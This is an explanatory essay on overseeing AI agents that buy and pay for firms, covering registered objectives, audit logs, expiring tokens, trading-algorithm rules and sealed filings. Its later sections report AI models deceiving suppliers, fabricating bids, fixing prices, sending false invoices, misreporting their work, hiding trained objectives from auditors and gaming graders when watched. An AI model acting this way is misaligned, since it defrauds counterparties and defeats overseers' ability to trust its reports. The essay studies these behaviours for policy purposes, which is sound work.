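# Governing AI agents that transact: registered objectives, audit logs, expiring authority and interoperability standards

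## What is an autonomous economic agent, and what do the four proposals ask of it?

An autonomous economic agent is an AI agent that buys, sells, negotiates or pays on behalf of a person or firm. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts with little step-by-step direction. Someone gives it a goal, such as furnishing an office within a budget, and it plans the steps and carries them out, including those that commit money. Four proposals for overseeing such agents are to register what each agent should achieve, keep machine-readable records of what it does, limit how long its authority lasts, and set common technical standards that let agents and firms deal with each other safely.

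*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes how these systems work. A central language model breaks the goal into smaller tasks and retrieves the information it needs for each from external storage, which serves as memory. The agent also calls other software through application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to exchange requests. These calls matter most for commerce because they let an agent submit a user's login details and execute a payment.

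Software traded long before AI agents did. A program that sells a share whenever the price falls below $50 follows a rule that a person wrote, and it can do nothing else. Pricing algorithms are less rigid. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) notes that algorithms already set prices on digital platforms, and that independent algorithms in repeated pricing games have learned to keep prices above the competitive level. But a pricing algorithm, even one that learns, only picks a price. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft AI, proposed testing whether an AI could turn a $100,000 investment into $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. An agent given that task would also have to choose the products, customers and marketing.

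A chatbot that recommends a chair falls outside the definition too, since a person still makes the purchase. The line is blurry in practice. For example, ChatGPT's Wallet feature completes purchases with the user's approval, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). The user makes the final decision, at least if they read what they approve.

OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025, which typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries or book flights. The company's current personal agents, called Dots, date from September 2026. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, and on 2 December OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 one (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Meta launched a rival, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Meta says users can have Muse "open a browser,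 fill out forms, and negotiate on their behalf" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). However, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money.

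Companies can use the same kind of software for their own purchasing. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists two business plans that include Dots, and ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, has them switched on by default. Companies can also build their own agents, and in November 2024 the payments company Stripe published a framework for adding payments to an agent's work.

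### An order for forty chairs

Suppose a firm tells its agent to buy 40 office chairs for at most $6,000 in total, from sellers on the approved list, by Friday at 17:00. The firm is the principal, the party for whom the agent acts. The company that supplies or operates the agent is the provider, and the furniture seller is the counterparty. The power to place the order is delegated authority, and the limits on goods, amount, sellers and time are its scope.

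These parties see different parts of the same purchase. A typical arrangement looks like this:

| Party | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The firm (principal) | Its own instruction, the agent's report, the invoice, the chairs | Most of the offers that the agent passed over, and why |
| The provider | The text going into and out of the model, and the agent's calls to other software | What the seller does with the order, and whether the chairs suit the firm |
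| The seller (counterparty) | The order, the delivery address, the payment | The price ceiling, the deadline, the approved list, and often whether a person or a program placed the order |
| The firm's bank | The amount, the payee and the time | The instruction, and often the goods |
| A regulator or court | Nothing, until someone hands over records | Whatever nobody recorded |

The seller would like proof that the firm authorised the order, because otherwise the firm might refuse to pay. But the firm has a good reason to keep the agent's spending limit secret, because a seller who knows that the agent can spend $6,000 may well quote $6,000. Useful proof of authority would therefore show that this order falls within the agent's scope without revealing the rest of that scope.

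### Why the firm cannot simply watch its agent

Kolt analyses arrangements like this one using the economics of principal-agent problems and the common law of agency. Principal-agent problems are the costs that arise when one party relies on another who has different aims or better information. Agency law sets out what an agent owes the person it acts for. Kolt does not argue that agency law governs software, and the prevailing view is that it does not. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the US rules, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

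The first difficulty is information asymmetry. Before the order, the firm cannot easily tell whether a general-purpose assistant is good at buying furniture. Afterwards it has 40 chairs and an invoice for, say, $5,900, but it cannot tell from these whether the agent searched carefully or took the first offer under the limit. A human agent has a legal duty to pass on facts that matter to the principal. With an AI agent, Kolt notes, what the model "knows" and whether it reports this accurately are open scientific questions. They also matter in practice. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, says that OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done.

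Authority is also a problem because the instruction has gaps. It is unclear whether the $6,000 includes delivery and tax, or whether the agent may buy 38 chairs if the seller has no more. Under the law, a human agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants and, in some circumstances, go back and ask, but each question uses up some of the time the firm hoped to save. The gaps are more dangerous when an agent pursues its stated goal very effectively. Kolt cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observes that when people leave something they care about out of an objective, an AI system will often find a solution that sets it to an extreme value. The chair instruction doesn't mention durability or returns, so an agent that simply minimised the price could buy flimsy chairs in a no-returns sale and still stay within its scope.

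Agency law also requires loyalty. For example, a human purchasing agent is not allowed to profit from a deal made for the principal. Kolt finds limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. For now, a conflict of interest is more likely to come from the provider, since for-profit companies build the most advanced agents. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that the company plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*. A provider with that business model earns more when its agent buys more, and if the cut differs between sellers, it has a reason to favor those that pay it more.

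The last of Kolt's problems is onward delegation. AutoGPT, an early experimental agent, could already create other agents to help with a task. The common law generally bars an agent from appointing a subagent unless the principal consents or an emergency makes it impossible to ask. If the chair agent hands the price search to a second agent and the payment to a third, the $6,000 limit may not apply to them, and the third agent may report only to the agent that called it, not to the firm.

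Human agents cause all of these problems too, and firms manage them with bonuses, supervision and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit. Kolt doubts that these remedies would work on AI agents. Bonuses do not influence software unless someone designs it to seek money, and an agent that sought money for itself would bring back the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to control. Supervision is difficult because an agent may compare hundreds of offers in the time a manager needs to read one. A firm that made the manager check every step would lose most of the benefit of having the agent.

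A less familiar difficulty is that a provider can copy a trained system as often as it likes. Suppose a technical fault starts two copies of the chair agent with the same instruction. Each buys 40 chairs for $6,000, which is within its limits, so a check on either copy alone would find nothing wrong. But the firm ends up with 80 chairs and a bill for $12,000. To prevent this, the limit has to apply to the task as a whole, with a single running total that every copy must consult.

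One response is to use software to monitor agents. Meta runs a separate agent, Sentinel, that helps keep Muse from doing things online that the user has not approved (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*). Kolt calls this direction promising but potentially perilous, because the monitoring agent is open to the same failures as the agent it monitors. For example, a misleading product page might fool both.

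I think Kolt's pessimism about monitoring applies with much less force to simple limits.

A bank can decline any charge above $6,000 without understanding the agent's reasoning or keeping pace with its search. Kolt also acknowledges that software has an advantage over human staff, because developers can design it to record its activities in detail automatically.

### Hashes, signatures, tokens and OAuth

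Limits and records of this kind rest on four pieces of ordinary internet technology, all of them older than AI agents.

A hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from any piece of data. SHA-256, a widely used formula, always produces a 256-bit code, whether the input is one line or a whole archive. Changing $6,000 to $6,001 in the chair instruction produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code. If the firm stores the hash of Monday's instruction, it can check on Friday whether the text is still the same. It has to store the hash somewhere safe, because if someone replaced both the text and the hash, the check wouldn't detect the change.

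A digital signature ties a text to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and can give anyone the matching public key. The signer's software typically computes a hash of the text and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches both the key and the exact text. A seller who receives a signed order can therefore tell that it was signed with the firm's private key and hasn't been altered since. But if the agent can use the key, a valid signature is no evidence that a person looked at the order.

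An access token is a string of characters that a program presents to another system as proof of permission, in place of a password. The issuer can attach limits to it. For example, a token might let an agent place orders but not change the delivery address, and it might expire on Friday at 17:00. Many tokens work for whoever holds them, so a thief who copies one can use it until it expires or the issuer cancels it.

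OAuth is the common protocol for granting one program access to another service, and it works by issuing such tokens. The current major version, OAuth 2.0, dates from 2012. Say the agent needs to use the firm's account with a furniture seller. In the usual sequence:

1. The agent's software sends the firm's office manager to the seller's own login page, with a request for a named permission such as "place orders".
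2. The manager logs in there and approves the request.
3. The seller's system returns a one-time code, which the agent's software exchanges for an access token.
4. The agent attaches the token to each request it makes.

The agent never handles the manager's password, and the firm can withdraw the agent's access without changing that password. But the seller decides how narrow the permissions are. If the narrowest one it offers is "place orders", the token does not contain the $6,000 ceiling, and some other system has to enforce it. Many websites do not issue such tokens to agents. Ortiz reports that Dots can now sign in to websites with passwords from a password manager. An agent that signs in this way can generally do whatever the account holder can do.

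### The four proposals

Each proposal answers a different question about the chair order.

- What is the agent for? The firm or the provider would file a declared objective, a written statement of what the agent is meant to achieve, in a register kept by a public or private body. A seller or regulator could then look up the agent's stated purpose and find out who answers for it.
- What did it do? An audit log would record the agent's actions in time order, together with the authority for each, in a form that other software can read. If 80 chairs arrived, the firm could trace which copy of the agent placed which order and on what instruction.
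- How long may it act? The agent's authority would end automatically on Friday at 17:00, and the firm could withdraw it sooner. A forgotten copy that was still running on Saturday would hold a token that no longer worked.
- Can others check? Interoperability standards would give firms, sellers and banks shared formats for identity, authority and records, such as the signed mandates in AP2, a payment protocol for agents that Google announced in 2025. The seller's system could then verify the order without a private arrangement with every provider.

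These measures help least with loyalty. A provider that takes a commission could comply with all four and still steer the firm towards a more expensive chair, unless the commission has to appear in the register or the log.

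## What could it mean to register an agent's objective?

An objective function scores every possible outcome so that a system can pick the one that scores highest. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) points out that the same traffic model will suggest different routes depending on whether a route planner's objective function minimises arrival time or fuel consumption. A regulator could ask the company for the function, read it, and run it on sample journeys.

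In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the objective has a standard form. The system receives a numerical reward r at each step, and training adjusts the system to increase the total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The developer has to specify how the system earns its reward, and could register that specification.

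### Why a language-model agent usually has no function to file

The agent that buys the 40 chairs is different, because several layers of training and text shape what it does, and none of them scores the possible outcomes of a furniture purchase. As Hadfield and Koh describe, a developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a sequence, then trains it to choose outputs that earn higher predicted scores from human evaluators or better fit a set of written principles. Filters and a system prompt are added after training. The system prompt is text that the provider adds to every conversation and that users generally cannot see. The firm's own request is the last layer.

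The training rewards are functions, but they are used to adjust the model's internal numbers, and the trained agent normally picks its next step without calculating them. What the model learned may also differ from what the reward measured. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write code with security holes. The model then suggested that a user who had troubles with their spouse hire an assassin, although nothing in the training concerned marriage or murder. Hadfield and Koh compare a reward to a contract, which can never cover every case, and conclude that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

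Several experiments, however, have found that language models choose as if they were maximising expected utility: they seem to score outcomes and weight each score by its probability. If that held up, a researcher could estimate an agent's utility function from its choices and file the estimate. But Hadfield and Koh also cite work that disputes whether these preferences are stable. Such an estimate would also measure the agent, whereas registering an objective means declaring it.

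### Five things a register could hold

A "registered objective" could therefore be any of five quite different documents. Here is the chair order written as each of them.

| What the register holds | The chair order in that form | What a regulator could test |
|---|---|---|
| A formula | Score = 1,000 × quality rating − total price in dollars; take the offer with the highest score | Whether the chosen offer scored highest, given a list of the offers the agent found |
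| The training reward | 1 point if a practice purchase followed the user's instructions, 0 if not, plus a score from human raters | Whether the provider really trained with that reward, given its training records |
| The instructions | The provider's system prompt, then "Buy 40 office chairs for at most $6,000 in total, from sellers on the approved list, by Friday at 17:00" | Whether the agent received exactly that text |
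| A plain statement of purpose | "Buys office furniture for the firm at good value" | Only gross departures, such as buying shares |
| Machine-checkable limits | Item = office chair; quantity = 40; total ≤ $6,000 with delivery and tax; seller on approved list; order placed by Friday 17:00 | Whether each order met every limit |

The formula depends on the dollar value of a point of quality, which few firms have worked out, even though it looks like the most rigorous option. Say the agent finds one set of chairs for $5,900 with a quality rating of 4.5 out of 5, and another for $4,800 with a rating of 3. If a point of quality is worth $1,000 to the firm, the formula scores them at −1,400 and −1,800, so the more expensive set scores higher. If a point is worth $500, the scores become −3,650 and −3,300, and the cheaper set scores higher. The formula also controls the purchase only if ordinary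 code computes the scores and the language model just collects the offers. An agent that stopped after finding a single offer would pass the test every time.

The training reward is the same for every customer, so it doesn't specify what any one of them wants to buy. Registering it would expose incentives that customers can't see. For example, a regulator would be able to find out if a provider gave its model extra reward for buying from sellers that pay a commission.

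The instructions have a more direct effect on the order, and a hash is enough to show whether anyone has changed them. But a register of instructions would need a new entry for every errand, and providers generally keep their system prompts hidden. Filing the firm's request would also leave its ambiguities unresolved, such as whether $6,000 includes delivery.

A statement of purpose can remain unchanged for years, and anyone can understand it, but it gives a regulator very little to measure. An agent that spent the full $6,000 on the flimsiest chairs on the market would still be buying office furniture, and the firm would have to argue about whether the chairs were "good value".

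The limits are the easiest to test, since software can pass or fail every order without looking inside the model. But they are not really an objective, because a regulator can learn from them only what the firm will tolerate, not what it wants. An agent that searches for two days and pays $4,800 would pass, and so would one that takes the first offer at $6,000.

### Proposals for agents

In current proposals, the nearest thing to a register of objectives is an optional field called "intent". Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe it in an article that draws on a workshop held on 8 and 9 August 2026 with 25 people from universities, AI labs, standards bodies and industry. An agent would file a profile with a third-party registry, and counterparties could query parts of it. The profile's intent field would hold "a high-level description of what this agent is attempting to achieve".

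The field is a minor part of the design. The article lists it among additional data whose use depends on the context, but gives a separate heading to what the agent may do and who approved it. The chair agent's profile could therefore contain the $6,000 limit and no purpose. Hadfield and colleagues say that the scheme needs no new law or government body and could start with voluntary adoption by industry. They describe no check on whether a stated intent is true, so a dishonest operator could enter the same bland sentence as an honest one.

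Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, puts the objective somewhere else. In this design the registration record for an agent has five entries: an identifier, a hash of the model's architecture and weights (the numbers that training adjusts), information about its training, its scores on entry tests, and the time of registration. There is no objective among them. It appears in the contract for each task, which Baxi writes as a tuple, or ordered list:

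C = (O, Φ, V, T_min, r, p)

For the chair order, O is the task objective, "buy 40 office chairs". Φ is the set of machine-verifiable constraints, which would be the limits in the last row of the table. V is a verification function that takes the agent's output, such as the order confirmation, and returns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. T_min is the lowest tier of agent that may take the job, r is the payment for doing it, and p is the penalty for breaking a constraint. Φ and V determine nearly all of what the agent must do, since it would still be paid for satisfying V even if O were vague or wrong.

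An agent's tier comes from tests of whether it keeps to constraints, resists fabricated information, and changes its position when it should. The lowest of the three results sets the tier. Each tier caps the total penalties an agent may have at stake at once. With a cap of $10,000, for example, an agent could hold one chair contract with a $6,000 penalty but not two.

The design only admits tasks that someone can specify formally, with constraints a machine can verify. An agent cannot earn money from any other task within the system. This excludes open-ended creative work, exploratory research and strategic reasoning without a well-defined goal. Baxi calls this the most significant limitation and suggests that a human co-signer could accept liability for the parts a machine cannot check. Even in the chair order, a machine can easily verify "forty chairs for at most $6,000" but not "comfortable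 chairs", unless the firm replaces comfort with something measurable, such as a customer rating above 4. Sellers would then have a reason to inflate their ratings.

Baxi acknowledges that nobody has yet tried the system in a simulation or a pilot. The hash covers the architecture and weights, so a provider could apparently rewrite its system prompt to favor certain sellers and keep its certification. One of the three theorems is also wrong. It states that the economy's safety, defined as the agents' average robustness weighted by exposure, never falls as more agents join. The proof shows that a newcomer adds a non-negative amount, but an average falls whenever the newcomer scores below it. If one agent has $10,000 at stake and a robustness of 0.9, and a second joins with $1,000 at stake and a robustness of 0.5, the average drops from 0.9 to about 0.86.

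Reward Reports predate commercial purchasing agents. A policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (February 2022), proposed them as documents to help designers and regulators evaluate a reinforcement learning system before its release. Gilbert and colleagues turned them into "living documents" that developers would keep updating. A report would set out what the system optimises for, why the designers chose that, and what evidence would show that their assumptions were wrong. Gilbert and colleagues contrast these reports with model cards, the standard summaries of a model's properties, which don't track how a system changes in use.

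The framework also applies to language models. The conversation so far is treated as the system's situation, each reply as an action, and measures such as users' thumbs-up ratings as the reward. Gilbert and colleagues wrote a sample report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta. In a report on a purchasing agent, the provider might explain that it trains the agent to complete purchases, expects completed purchases to mean satisfied customers, and would count a rise in returns as evidence against that. If the provider later started to optimise for commission income, it would have to disclose this in the next version. The report would never include the firm's chair order, because it covers the system and not the task.

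### What regulators ask of trading algorithms

Securities regulators have dealt with a version of this question for years with trading algorithms. Their rules are the best evidence of what a compulsory register might look like, though most trading algorithms are much narrower than AI agents.

India has the most elaborate system for small investors. The Securities and Exchange Board of India's circular *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025) requires brokers to get the stock exchange's permission for each trading algorithm they offer and its approval for any change. Orders from an algorithm carry an identifier issued by the exchange. The exchange can trace an order to its algorithm and use a kill switch on that algorithm alone. Investors who write their own algorithms have to register only those that exceed a certain speed, which is ten orders per second according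 to the National Stock Exchange's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025). Slower algorithms use a standard tag.

SEBI classes an algo as white-box if the user can see and reproduce its logic, and as black-box otherwise. The provider of a black-box algo must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on the algo, and register the algo again whenever its logic changes. However, the circular only requires the provider to confirm to the exchange that the report exists, not to file it.

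After several delays, the rules have applied to all stockbrokers since 1 April 2026, the date SEBI (2025) set in a later circular. Some enforcement is automatic, with the NSE rejecting any order that is marked non-algorithmic but carries an algo identifier. That check cannot catch an automated order with no identifier, so brokers also need systems to detect those. Labels can still be wrong. In November 2026 the exchange warned brokers against classing ordinary investors as "tech-savvy", a category for people who program their own algos, according to Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026). Brokers must get each such client to confirm in writing that they qualify, or face a penalty of ₹5,000 per client, up to ₹100,000. SEBI is also finalising guidelines on responsible use of AI, which will include kill switches and human oversight (IANS, *SEBI plans graded broker compliance, AI sandbox and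 corporate bond market reforms*, 2026).

An agent built on a language model would surely count as a black box under these definitions. If every new model version or edited system prompt counted as a change of logic, its provider might have to register it again every few weeks. The speed threshold would also not suit such agents well. It makes sense for an exchange guarding against floods of orders, but the chair agent can spend the firm's whole budget on a single order.

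A 2017 European Union regulation on transaction reports requires investment firms to assign a code to each algorithm that makes or carries out an investment decision. The firm chooses the code, which helps supervisors group trades by algorithm but does not show what the algorithm is for. To find out, supervisors can ask the firm to describe its trading strategies under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets.

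ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, defines a strategy as decision logic that "autonomously pursues a defined trading objective". Its examples are market making (offering to both buy and sell), arbitrage (profiting from price differences) and executing orders well. These objectives are short labels, closer to statements of purpose than to formulas. But ESMA also says that a strategy must produce observable trading behaviour and that supervisors must be able to test it and distinguish it from other strategies, which is more than the intent field requires.

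The briefing shows how hard it is to decide what counts as one objective. Some firms may group many instruments and markets into one strategy, and others may claim thousands. Purchasing agents would raise the same problem. "Buys goods for businesses" could cover everything a provider sells, while a separate entry for every order would give a regulator too many filings to review. ESMA also expects new tests after any material change, and lists retraining a machine-learning component as a change that may require them. It warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

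Under EU trading rules, an order counts as algorithmic trading if an algorithm set its price, quantity or timing, even when a trader has to authorise it first. A similar rule for AI agents would cover purchases that the user approves with a click. The law firm Linklaters notes in *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* that the trading rules do not specifically address AI, although a trading system that meets the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system must comply with that law too.

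The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed going much further in Regulation Automated Trading, which it published in December 2015 and revised in November 2016. The rule would have required certain automated traders to register even if they held no customers' money, and to hand over their source code without a subpoena. Both ideas met strong opposition in the first round of comments. The CFTC voted three to two to drop the plan in *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020). It also said it would not pursue other proposals to register more kinds of traders or to compel them to reveal source code without a subpoena.

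The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles*, now a final rule, began as a proposal that exchanges should prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, put risk controls on all electronic orders, and report significant disruptions. This approach relies on limits and doesn't require anyone to know what a trader is trying to achieve.

Even if the CFTC had won access to source code, the precedent would be of limited use for AI agents. An inspector can read a simple trading program and find the line that makes it sell below $50. When an agent runs on a language model, its choice of which chair to buy comes from hundreds of billions of weights, and there is no equivalent line to find.

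### Keeping the price limit secret

Traders opposed the source-code plan partly because their code is valuable intellectual property. For a firm that buys chairs, the sensitive part of an agent's objective may be a single number, such as the highest price the firm will pay.

Suppose the seller would accept $4,800 for the 40 chairs and the firm will pay up to $6,000. A sale then produces a gain of $1,200, and the price determines how they divide it. If a public register shows the firm's limit, the seller can quote $6,000 and keep the whole gain.

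A seller who does not know the limit has to be more careful. Suppose the seller thinks the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $4,800 and $6,400, and makes one take-it-or-leave-it quote, p. The chance that the firm accepts is (6,400 − p) ÷ 1,600, and the seller gains p − 4,800 if it does. Multiplying the two gives the seller's expected gain, which is greatest when p is $5,600, halfway between the two ends of the range. The firm accepts, and pays $400 less than it would have if the seller had known its limit.

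Competition reduces the damage. If another approved seller would supply the same chairs for $5,000, the first cannot charge much more than that, even if it can see the firm's limit in the register. But a published limit might also give the sellers' pricing software a figure to settle on, and such software has already learned to keep prices high without such a figure. The Friday deadline also reveals how urgent the order is, and the weight in the formula reveals how much extra the firm would pay for better chairs.

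Publishing a limit sometimes helps the buyer. If the firm registers a ceiling of $5,000 and cannot raise it before Friday, a seller who would accept $4,800 does better to take $5,000 than to lose the sale. Hadfield and Koh trace this logic to the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people can gain by having an agent with different incentives bargain for them. The best agent is often one that is less desperate to agree, and it is easier to design such software than to find such a person. But Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom. If the seller's agent also registers a binding minimum of $5,800, no sale can take place and the whole $1,200 gain from trade is lost.

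Most buyers will want to keep their real limits private, so a register could take sealed filings, in which the firm gives the registry the full text and the registry keeps it from sellers. Hadfield and colleagues suggest data escrow, in which a neutral third party stores the information and discloses it through due process of law if the agent causes harm. SEBI told India's exchanges to consider similar protections, including non-disclosure agreements and encrypted submissions. NSE makes most retail strategies run on the broker's servers, partly for confidentiality. If the law allows it, a regulator could inspect an entry in a sealed register before anything goes wrong, but it could not do so with escrow that opens only after harm. The registry would be an attractive target for thieves because it would hold the spending limits of thousands of firms.

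Sealing fails if the registry answers too many questions. A seller who could ask whether a given price is within the limit could start with $5,600, then ask about the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. Eleven questions are enough to find any whole-dollar limit between $4,800 and $6,400. The registry would therefore have to answer questions only about an order that the firm had already signed.

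With hashed filing, the firm publishes only the hash of its text and keeps the text secret. In a dispute, the firm produces the text and a regulator checks that it matches the hash. A plain hash would not protect the limit, because a seller who knew the standard wording could compute the hash for each of the 1,601 whole-dollar limits in that range in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the text before hashing it and keep that number secret too.

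Hashed filing leaves the regulator most dependent on the firm. Nobody else can read the entry until the firm produces the original text, and a firm with something to hide could claim to have lost it. The firm could also file one hash for a $6,000 limit and another for $9,000, then produce whichever text suited it. To prevent this, the register would have to tie each task to a single dated entry.

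The firm could combine these methods by publishing a line saying that its agent buys office furniture, putting a hash of the limits next to it, and leaving the full text in escrow. Sellers would learn nothing that helps them set a price, but a court could still find out what the firm had authorised on Monday.

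## Does a registered objective tell regulators how the agent will behave?

Usually only in outline. A filing records what someone wanted an agent to do, and there are three separate reasons why the agent's behaviour may turn out differently or do harm anyway:

- The declaration may omit something the firm cares about. The agent buys good chairs for $5,200, but gets that price by telling the seller about a cheaper rival offer that doesn't exist.
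- Training may have taught the agent to pursue something else. For example, it may have learned to favour sellers with fast checkout pages, whatever they charge.
- Many agents with lawful objectives may produce a harmful result together. The furniture sellers' pricing agents, each told to maximise profit, may all settle on prices well above the competitive level.

### Agents told to make money

Some of the clearest evidence on omissions comes from experiments that give an agent a business and a one-line goal. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. The agent also negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial, according to a summary by the independent research group Epoch AI, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever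 it takes to maximise the balance.

*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents and later observed that "my pricing coordination worked". Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deceptive or power-seeking conduct of earlier models, though Opus 4.8 also made less money. Deception then returned with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower", according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

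TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that one of Opus 5's rivals, GPT-5.6 Sol, suggested a minimum price to the other models and soon sold below it. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that these three newer models did not collude, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

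The goal was essentially the same for all of these models. Someone who read it in a register might have expected hard bargaining, and the phrase "whatever it takes" is itself a warning. But a regulator could not have predicted from the goal that Opus 4.8 would deal more honestly than Fable 5, or that the September models would stop fixing prices but keep lying.

In one experiment, the same declared objective led one AI model to fraud and another to idleness. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes how seven models each received $300, an unlocked computer and the directive to "make as much money as possible". The money was real, which matters because a model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave differently. Over 72 hours, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers more than $12,000 of invoices for work it had not done, which Bottleneck Labs voided. Grok 4.5 collected about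 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. Muse chose to sleep for more than 40 hours straight. None of the seven earned any revenue.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* also uses real businesses, with more rules. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that the rules included a ban on cold outreach and a requirement to give easy refunds. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, a result few people would have predicted from reading "make the most profit" in a register.

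An agent's behaviour also depends on its circumstances. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated small businesses run by agents, and many of the businesses went bankrupt. They found that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent chooses and how often it uses them, and that the tools available to a struggling agent were often harmful. An agent whose registered objective hasn't changed could therefore behave well in a test and badly after a poor quarter.

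A longer filing could add prohibitions, but nobody can list every necessary prohibition in advance. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI model attacked a real software project, although no declared objective described such conduct.

### Objectives hidden by training

Even a complete declaration would mislead a regulator if the model had learned to pursue a different objective. Researchers study this problem by training a model to have a secret objective and asking others to find it. In an early exercise (Marks et al., 2025), three of four teams found the objective, which was to exploit flaws in how training scored the model.

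In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to disclose it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

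The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. On the models whose training made them hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. Tools that read the model's internal activity did worse overall than the best tools that examined only its output, so access to the weights would not be enough to tell a regulator how an agent will behave.

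At these rates, a clean audit is fairly weak evidence that an agent has no hidden objective. Suppose that 10% of purchasing agents have a hidden objective and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 58% of hidden objectives, the chance that an agent with a clean result has one is 0.10 × 0.42 ÷ (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90), or about 4.5%. If it detects 22%, the chance is about 8%, only slightly below the original 10%.

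The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might find more. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours researchers implant on purpose may be easier to find than those that emerge from ordinary training, so the real figures could also be worse.

One of the 14 behaviours, which would be especially problematic in a purchasing agent, was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation. When it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. An agent that favoured one seller only when buying for hospitals would likewise pass most tests in which it bought for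 an office.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies an objective that training can produce unintentionally. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's output. The model may learn to do what the developer wants or whatever it thinks the grader rewards. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

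Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model sides with its grader or its developer by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A model that cared only about the developer's wishes would not side with the grader in either case.

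The models came from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and left out safety training. A copy from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%, so beliefs about the grader had more influence later in training. OpenAI did not release these models, and safety training might have reduced the effect, although Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard methods would be enough.

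A regulator who tests an agent against its registered objective is in effect grading it. A reward-seeking agent that recognises the test would follow the registered objective perfectly until the test ends. Højmark and colleagues expect such agents to be least reliable when oversight is absent or flawed, and an unmonitored order for 40 chairs is one such case.

### Lawful objectives that add up badly

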